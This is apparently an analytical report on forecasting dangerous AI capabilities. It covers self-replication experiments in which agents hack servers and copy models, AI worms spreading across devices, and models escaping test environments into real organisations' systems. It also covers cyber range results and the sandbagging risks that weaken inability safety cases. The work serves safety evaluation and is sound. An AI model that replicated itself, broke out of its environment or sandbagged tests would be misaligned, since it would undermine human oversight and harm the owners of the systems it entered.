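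An agent might not need to pass the identity check. Someone could open the account for it, or it could break into machines instead of renting them. The later replication experiments used the second route, which requires no identification. A score of zero on the check is good evidence against replication only by routes that include one, so the tester has to identify the possible routes correctly as well as measure the model's ability.

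### Why the score for the whole task can jump

Suppose replication takes four stages. A model succeeds at three of them 90% of the time, and at the fourth only 5% of the time. If the stages are independent, its chance of getting through all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.036

or about 4%. Now suppose the next model also reaches 90% on the fourth stage. Its chance is 0.9^4, or about 66%. The average score per stage has risen only from 69% to 90%, but the chance of completing the whole task has risen eighteenfold, exactly as much as the weak stage did.

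Perfecting the other three stages would have raised the first model's chance of success only from 4% to 5%. A much worse model, with a 30% chance on each of those stages and 5% on the fourth, would succeed about 0.1% of the time. If a tester ran each model ten times, the most likely result for both would be zero successes, even though improving one stage could raise the first model's chance to 66%.

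Averages over separate tasks can also make a model look too capable. If a task has four independent stages and a model's success rates on them average 60%, it will complete the whole task at most 13% of the time (0.6^4, when all four rates are equal), and never if one rate is zero. The 60% on RepliBench was therefore compatible with an agent that couldn't replicate at all.

Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the exact overall rate only if each rate is measured among the runs that reached that stage. When testers measure the stages separately, each one starts from a clean state. In a full run, the agent carries earlier mistakes into the next stage and has less room left in its context window (the text it can take into account at once), so the product may be too high. It may be too low if the agent notices that a stage failed and tries again.

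Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, with some ready-made tools for the last stage. Its overall success rate was therefore about 37%. Since no stage is close to zero, improving just one would not raise the total dramatically. Raising exploitation, the weakest stage, to 90% would bring the total to 63%.

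### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of all the stages together, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a server on an isolated network, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% in seven months.

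They also recorded how far each run got. In the table, each figure from "Copied the model" to "Copy answered" is the share of runs that completed that step, among those that had completed the step before. The figures leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Broke in | Copied the model | Started the copy | Copy answered | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
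| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 81% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 100% | 97% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96% | 44% | 0% | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 91% | 29% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94% | 85% | 41% | 100% | 33% |

All six models succeeded at breaking in more than 90% of the time, so better hacking explains almost none of the improvement. The models mainly got better at moving a large model to another machine and getting it to run there, which is routine work for anyone who manages servers. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models for this work.

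Opus 4.5 was far better than Opus 4 at copying the model and starting the copy, but its total score was only ten points higher because the copy seldom answered. With Opus 4.6's success rate on that last step, Opus 4.5 would have scored about 60%.

The results for OpenAI's models are an even stronger warning against treating a low score as a lasting inability. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 of the runs that they didn't refuse. GPT-5.1 accounted for 85 of those failures, so its success rate in this set-up was probably below 4%. That estimate was sound for GPT-5.1 but almost useless for predicting the performance of GPT-5.4, which came out four months later and succeeded a third of the time.

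Each Claude model had only 36 or 37 counted runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between 2 successes in 36 and 29 in 36.

Smaller models improved too. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-35B failed in all 25 runs, while its successor, which has the same number of parameters, succeeded in 13% of 31 runs. Another Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33%, the same rate as GPT-5.4. In a separate demonstration, that model spread through three further servers in sequence from a single instruction. At 33% per server, three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is likely.

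The scaffold probably matters a lot. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself 70% of the time when researchers gave it access to the target and a simple scaffold. That model was a generation older than the one that scored zero in Palisade's test.

### How soft was the test?

Air and colleagues made the targets easy. They planted one simple weakness in each server, and exploiting it led directly to the login details for the whole machine, which real applications seldom expose in this way. The servers had no firewall, intrusion detection or human monitoring. The researchers also named the target and told the agent what to do, so the test measured whether models can replicate when asked, not whether they would try unprompted.

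The closed models also copied a Qwen model rather than themselves, because an agent that uses Claude or GPT through the developer's service has no access to the weights. To copy itself, a runaway Claude would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic. Stealing weights is the first of RepliBench's four abilities, and Palisade did not test it.

Every target also had chips powerful enough to run the copied model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable, which they didn't test. On the other hand, they didn't tune their scaffolds for any open-weight model or fine-tune a model for replication. They also attribute many late failures to full context windows and file transfers that timed out. Someone who worked on those problems could probably raise the scores.

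Outside experts mostly accepted the result but doubted its importance. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the outcome might look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence called the agent's work fairly standard intrusion and said that copying a whole language model is nothing like copying a small worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself). One of the Qwen models takes up about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data around a monitored network would be easy to notice.

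The objection about soft targets is now somewhat weaker for the break-in stage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had looked for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers had not planted weaknesses in any of those organisations. But these incidents are evidence only about breaking in, and don't show whether a copy would have survived there.

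The objection about size is strong against the largest models and weaker against small ones. In October 2026, Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman studied whether a small model could run on cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

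*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the test of the full sequence, in which researchers planted an AI worm on one of eight simulated devices and told it to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the steps. But small models improved without retraining when they left notes for later copies of themselves. Their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

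Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. These criticisms fairly weaken the evidence that an AI worm could spread through real homes. They matter less for the comparison between models, because the small models failed under the same favourable conditions in which GLM-5.2 succeeded.

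Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The small models resemble the leading models of 2025, which were good at many steps of autonomous replication but poor at completing the whole process. Palisade's figures show how quickly such a model can improve, though they cover models from only two developers.

### What the low scores were worth

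The low scores of 2023 to 2025 were good evidence that the models of those years couldn't replicate on their own, but poor evidence that the inability would last. The best model's score on the 11 RepliBench families rose more than twelvefold in about two and a half years, even though there was no commercial demand for the skill.

Failing all the easy parts of a task seems to be strong evidence of lasting inability only if those parts are short and simple enough that a general model anywhere near the skill could manage some of them. RepliBench's parts of replication are long jobs, such as setting up a control system for a network of machines. In early 2023 the best model failed almost all of them. But a model can fail them all because it is bad at long jobs in general, and developers were about to put a great deal of work into improving that.

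No one has published an attempt to train a 2023 model for replication, so it is hard to judge whether a modest but determined effort could have reached the abilities of later general models sooner. In 2025 the scores for separate stages were already a better guide than the total. Models were good at breaking in and dealing with cloud companies but bad at running a copy of themselves, a skill that developers had many other reasons to improve.

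Nobody has yet shown the full sequence in real conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, judged that loss of control would require an AI system to use several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, which current systems could not do. Tests by Palisade and Anthropic have since demonstrated the sequence, but only over short periods and on machines set up for the purpose. Neither test required a leading closed model to steal its own guarded weights, earn money to pay for its computing or hide from people trying to shut it down. The UK AI Security Institute has also found no sign of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

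Hiding differs from the other stages because an agent has to keep succeeding at it. If a copy had a 95% chance of surviving each week, its chance of lasting a year would be only about 7%. A population of copies could still grow if each one made more than one successor on average before somebody removed it. The survival rate and the number of successors both depend on how hard defenders look, and no experiment has measured either outside a laboratory.

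Spillover from marketed skills will probably help less with hiding than it did with copying. Customers pay for agents that keep a server running for months, and some of that skill would carry over, but they have much less use for agents that keep a server running while its owner tries to turn it off.

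## Forecasts for lagging domains and how they fared

The replication scores show that a weakness can disappear quickly even if nobody trains models to overcome it. A forecaster also has to say when it will disappear, but few organisations have published dated estimates for a dangerous skill and then checked them against later models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this for hacking, and models have repeatedly improved faster than it estimated.

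### Cyber time horizons

AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its narrow cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It uses these times and a model's success rates to calculate the model's time horizon at 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

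In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out, while the eight-month trend went back to early 2023. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, a single curve fitted to the whole period would not show the change. Over two years, the horizon would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second.

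The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But every model in that check came out before the next jump, so the check could not have revealed that the jump was coming.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, six months of growth would give a horizon of about 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert eight to 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but that can't explain a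 gap this large.

AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction, so it made no forecast that failed. But anyone who extended the doubling time into the future in February had a forecast that was much too low by April. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are now too easy to show which. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

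Epoch AI tried to measure the surprise by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). An error of seven months hardly matters in a ten-year forecast, but it matters a lot to a government that tests a model in January and doesn't plan to test the next one until the summer.

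The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws that have already been described to them. Epoch AI is less sure that models suddenly got better at finding new ones. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Part of the apparent jump therefore probably came from spending more than before to use a skill that models already had.

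### The range that AISI expected to last

According to AISI, the best models could barely do beginner-level cyber tasks two years before Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By then, AISI had decided to build cyber ranges with stronger defences.

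The hardest of these so far is Zero Energy, which took AISI five months to design, build and secure. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected it to go unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

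Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate Windows environments for corporate, management and research work, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on each machine. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. The models started on an attacker's machine with network access but no login for the company's Windows domains. AISI told them only to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's administrator.

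| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. With so few runs, the true success rate of either Astra model could be as low as about 77%, but even that would be far above GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

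The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions. The machines lacked the security updates issued since September, and AISI turned off a group of Windows protections for stored login secrets because they worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

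The most important flaw was a mistake in the router's configuration, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over any of the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore much better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

Other conditions may have made the scores too low, particularly GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million, the largest AISI had used for its narrow tasks earlier in the year, would have cut off at least half of its successful runs. A tester using that limit could have reported a mediocre score for a model that succeeds almost every time.

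According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest bias, because forecasters who have made full use of what they know should be about as likely to revise down as up. AISI's staff build the tests and try models before the public does, so if they have forecast too low all year, outsiders with less information probably have too.

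### Deliberate training or spillover

Knowing why cyber skills rose so fast would help forecasters, but the two leading developers give different accounts. OpenAI deliberately trained for these skills, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026. This was also the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI called the rating a precaution because it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Nine months later, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, the top level.

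Anthropic, by contrast, attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to spillover alone. The model did improve a great deal on general work. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, it scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 16.6 points above Opus 4.6. But Beren's guess that Anthropic used direct RL training on cyberattacks may still be right, and nobody outside the company can check.

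The timing slightly favours spillover. If targeted training were the main cause, OpenAI should have been ahead in the spring, because by its own account it had started such training and Anthropic had not. Instead, Epoch AI found Anthropic's Mythos Preview well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports that AISI concluded from its tests of GPT-5.5 that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. This would be expected if the gains came from general skills that both companies were working on anyway.

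But general training doesn't improve every model at the same rate. Epoch AI reports that on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether models can carry out a whole attack, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, although both are strong general models. A forecaster who saw only those two scores would have underestimated what AI could do.

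The cyber skills also improved unevenly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the security company that developed CyScenarioBench, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. On short challenges, average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The pattern fits the expectation that spillover helps least with evasion, a skill that few customers pay for. But this is only one pair of models, and evasion may also be harder to practise.

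### ARC-AGI-3, a second record

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

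The 30 points between those two scores are an elicitation gap, because the model was the same and only the test set-up differed. The rest of the rise came with newer models. When OpenAI announced the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 99.9% and wrote that the model had beaten the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. The 99.9% almost certainly came from a different set-up, because Astra's successor scored only 70.3% on the standard one.

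Less is known about whether OpenAI trained its models on similar games. An adapted set-up proves that somebody worked on the software around the model, but it is no evidence either way about training. Developers had reasons to try, since ARC Prize offers prize money and publishes some of the games for practice, and journalists report the score of every major release. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), so the rise in scores doesn't depend on one company's adaptations.

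In March, AI scored under 1% on tasks that any person can do, in a domain that had only just got its benchmark. The low score came from neglect of the domain, though it looked like a sign of something missing from the technology. Publishing the benchmark was about to end that neglect by giving developers a grader, a practice set and a reason to care about the domain.

### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about AI and epidemics. Its paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports that most of them did not expect an AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. Tests that the institute ran with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had matched such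 a team by April 2025.

By the time the institute published the forecasts, the event had already happened. The experts were wrong as much about what AI could already do as about how fast it was improving, and better information about current models would have corrected much of the error. The error also mattered for their view of the risk, because the median expert thought that AI with such skills would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

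The experts were less wrong about laboratory skill in general than about this test. In OpenAI's tests that summer, every model, including o3, scored below the median expert at correcting published protocols. To forecast when AI will acquire a skill, forecasters have to pick a test to represent it, and two tests of much the same skill gave opposite results within months.

Expert forecasts have also been too low in a domain that developers were openly working on. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

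Google DeepMind got a better result by asking professional forecasters about specific tests. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues tested the first Gemini models on persuasion, cyber skills, self-proliferation (much the same as autonomous replication) and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities and asked the forecasters when models would first score highly. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the skill. By early 2026, models were doing well on other organisations' cyber and replication tests. The comparison is loose because those tests had different tasks and pass marks, but it puts both skills within the forecast range, towards the early end.

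### Catch-ups that didn't come on time

Forecasts of fast catch-up have failed too. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, software could read some kinds of scan very well, but no system could do the whole job and hospitals were still hiring radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong on timing but not on direction.

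In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, a small one in Austin with human safety monitors in the cars.

Companies had invested heavily in medical imaging and self-driving cars for years, and both fields have plenty of data, so neglect doesn't explain either failure. In both fields, the forecaster seems to have seen quick progress on common cases and assumed that rare ones would improve just as fast. But training includes few rare cases, and a mistake in driving or medicine can kill someone, so a system that does well on average may still be far below the level people need.

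Hacking tests are more forgiving because an attacker who fails on a private copy of a program can try again and needs to succeed only once. This is a good reason to expect AI to catch up faster in hacking than in driving, whatever the initial scores. It also makes the record in hacking a poor guide to domains where reliability matters most.

### A simple model of the timing

The following formula separates the things a forecaster has to guess. The numbers that go with it here are only illustrations.

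P(threshold passed by time t) = q(1 − e^(−λ(t−c)))

Here t is the number of years from now, λ is the yearly rate at which developers turn to the domain, c is the time they need to reach the threshold once they start, and q is the share of domains that respond to the work. If t is less than c, the probability is zero.

The formula assumes that developers start work on a neglected domain at random, at a constant rate λ. The chance that they still haven't started after s years is e^(−λs). For AI to pass the threshold by time t, they have to start by t − c, which has probability 1 − e^(−λ(t−c)). Multiplying by q allows for domains where the work would fail.

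Suppose that λ is 0.5, which means developers take two years on average to start work on a weak domain. Suppose also that catching up takes half a year and that 60% of domains respond to the work. To catch up within two years, developers must start within the first year and a half, and the chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. Multiplying by 0.6 gives a chance of about 32% that the domain catches up in time. So even if most weak domains would catch up after half a year's work, a particular low score would still have about a two in three chance of lasting two years.

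Spillover adds a second way past the threshold. Let σ be the yearly rate at which general progress carries a responsive domain over the threshold with nobody aiming at it. The domain then stays below only if neither route has worked, and for t of at least c the formula becomes

P = q(1 − e^(−λ(t−c) − σt))

If σ is also 0.5, the chance within two years rises from 32% to about 50%. The relative difference is greatest early on. After six months, the formula without spillover gives zero, because no targeted effort could have started and finished by then, while the formula with spillover gives 13%. An assessor who relies on a low score for only six months can mostly ignore targeted efforts that haven't begun, but can't ignore the next general release.

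The table shows the two-year result when one guess changes and the others stay the same.

| Change from the first example | Chance within two years |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Developers turn to the domain twice as often (λ = 1) | 47% |
| 90% of domains respond (q = 0.9) | 47% |
| Catching up takes three months (c = 0.25) | 35% |
| Catching up takes 18 months (c = 1.5) | 13% |
| General progress also helps (σ = 0.5) | 50% |

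Shortening the assumed catch-up time from six months to three barely changes the forecast, because most of the delay comes from waiting for someone to start. But assuming a catch-up time that is much too short makes the forecast badly wrong. This is roughly what happened with robotaxis, where the work was already under way and the remaining question was how long it would take.

Real domains break these assumptions. The rate λ is not constant, since a new benchmark or a frightening demonstration can draw every developer to a domain at once, as the launch of ARC-AGI-3 may have done. The share q depends on the threshold as well as the domain. For example, work on driving produced good driver assistance long before it produced driverless taxis. q may also differ by route, since spillover might reach domains that targeted training can't, such as those where nobody can grade the attempts.

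The cyber and ARC-AGI-3 records can't be used to estimate q, because both became well known by responding. Estimating it would require a complete list of weak domains, checked on a fixed date, which would also give a better prior.

In the model, a lack of progress is evidence about whether a domain will ever respond. In the first example, 40% of domains never respond. If a domain is still below the threshold after two years, the probability that it is one of them rises from 40% to about 59%. With spillover it rises to about 79%, because a responsive domain could have improved in two ways and would probably have improved in at least one. Two years below the threshold are therefore stronger evidence of lasting inability in a domain close to what developers already train for than in a remote one, provided that someone kept testing the newest models with an up-to-date set-up and a large enough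 budget.

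## What safety assessments may conclude from a low score

A low score that is nearly useless for predicting whether a weakness will last for years can still help a company decide whether to release a model. The company only has to judge whether anyone likely to misuse the model could get it to do the dangerous task before the next test. A low score can help with that as long as the company knows how hard its testers tried and when they will test again.

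Engineers in other industries set out such arguments in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers maintain the document from the start of development until they retire the system. The simplest safety case for an AI model is the argument that it is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards, known as an inability argument.

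### The cyber template

Most developers already rely on inability arguments, whether or not they spell them out. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote one out in full for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, so that people could see where it might fail. They start from the claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and split it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test.

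| Step | Claim in their example | What the claim takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The AI can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | Experts have found the easiest ways to do serious harm, and a model that fails at these will fail at harder ones |
| Proxy tasks | The AI stays below the apprentice's level on two sets of CTF challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | The challenges resemble real attacks, and somebody has measured how well real apprentices do on them |
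| Evaluation settings | It stays below that level when it works alone, when a tester guides it and when it assists a person | Attackers wouldn't use it in some other, more effective way |
| Results | The recorded scores are below the threshold in every setting | The testers made no serious errors and got the model's best performance |

In a neglected domain, the assumption most likely to fail is the last one in the table, that the testers got the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. The testers may not have worked hard enough, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The template assumes, without evidence, that these are the only two.

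The amount of elicitation testers need to do depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unskilled attacker. Goemans and colleagues want testers to prepare for a sophisticated attacker by giving the model tools and a scaffold, fine-tuning it, and revising this setup until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss probably didn't meet that standard, since the trained model was still sending commands that its tools couldn't parse.

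Even thorough testers can miss ways to improve a model's performance. People who find a better scaffold may keep it to themselves, and a government may have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than anything available to the testers. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that an unexpected gain doesn't make the model dangerous, but they don't say how conservative it should be.

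Elicitation also matters in the first row, though less obviously. A model can fail an easy attack for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as giving its answer in the wrong format, and then succeed at a harder one. Testers who stop after the easy attacks would miss that success.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that developers could attach probabilities. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of its risk models, 90% sure of its proxy tasks, 95% sure that it used the right settings and made no errors, but only 70% sure that it elicited the model's full capabilities. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 57%. Raising the last figure to 90% raises that chance to 73%. The other 27% is the chance that the argument fails to show that the model is safe, not the chance that the model is dangerous.

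The template covers only attacks that resemble known ones. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, with plans to revise the safety case and to take the model offline in an emergency. They point out that harm could come faster than the response, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

### Scores close to the threshold

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also uses an inability argument as its example, but warns that a case built this way might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. The AI Security Institute is more positive, and thinks the cyber argument in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* is a good one for models with low enough capabilities. But it thinks confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold itself and possible sandbagging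 matter more.

The experiments on small efforts show roughly how far below a threshold a model's score needs to be. Retries added about 23 points in one experiment, and a better scaffold added nearly ten in another. If the threshold is 50%, a model that scores 5% on one attempt would stay below it even with both gains. A model that scores 35% would not, so its developer would have to test it with retries and a better scaffold before claiming that it is below the threshold.

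Once a model is too close, the institute expects developers to add other arguments, for example that safeguards prevent misuse. These usually still need some claim about inability. For instance, a developer that relies on safeguards against human misuse also has to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm on its own initiative.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

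OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had not yet shown that Astra had them, but it could no longer rely on an inability argument for cyber. On 1 September, after more tests, it rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. Acting when it could not rule out the capabilities, instead of waiting for proof, gave OpenAI more than three extra weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

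### Whose effort the test must match

Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do after release, in situations the tests didn't cover. For either purpose, the developer replaces something it can't test with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. A team of testers stands in for the human attackers. The stand-in for the released model is one that the developer has prompted or trained to behave as badly as it plausibly could.

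A low score in a neglected domain mostly raises the question of what people might do with the model, because someone could give it the practice it lacks. Autonomous replication also raises the question of what the model might do on its own. A person could tell a model to spread, as Palisade's researchers did, or a model could try to spread without being told.

Clymer finds the model's own behaviour much harder to bound, mainly because of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for fine-tuning, which should stop the model from holding back, and five for the final test. If one of the test tasks is secretly cooperating with other copies of itself, the model might be hiding only that skill, and the fine-tuning would not have covered it. Ten tasks are too few to make this unlikely.

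Clymer raises another difficulty by imagining a model that keeps learning over a month of use, although its developer trained it only on tasks lasting a few days. No short test would show what it could do by the end of the month, and the developer might not be able to train it to show that skill early. Anthropic's small models got better at setting up copies once they left notes for later copies, a modest example of learning during use.

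Clymer limits most of his analysis to what he calls stationary deployments, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Real deployments change, mainly because researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. He suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed ones. The developer tests the model under conditions a little more favourable to an attacker than today's, and repeats the test as methods improve. Testers can read the same published methods as a lone attacker, so they don't have to outdo every researcher.

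This works only if the developer can still do something about a bad result. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, it can add safeguards or stop offering the model. Once it has published the weights, it can repeat the test but can't take the model back, so it has to forecast at release what the best methods of the following years will add. Goemans and colleagues also think that a safety case for an open release needs more foresight. If thieves copied a closed model's weights, the developer would be in the same position, so an inability argument that depends on retesting also depends on good security.

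The claim a low score can support depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. For a closed model, a developer might be able to say that nobody with fewer resources than its testers can get the model past the threshold under present conditions, and that it will test the model again by March. For an open-weight model, the claim has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### How many months a margin buys

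If testing recurs, the safety margin has to be large enough to last until the next test. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a developer has before its models reach a danger threshold:

months left = d × log2(T / (g × s))

Here s is the measured time horizon, T is the horizon at which the danger begins, and d is the horizon's doubling time in months. Full elicitation would multiply s by the elicitation factor g, so g × s is the estimated true horizon today. The logarithm gives the number of doublings left before it reaches T.

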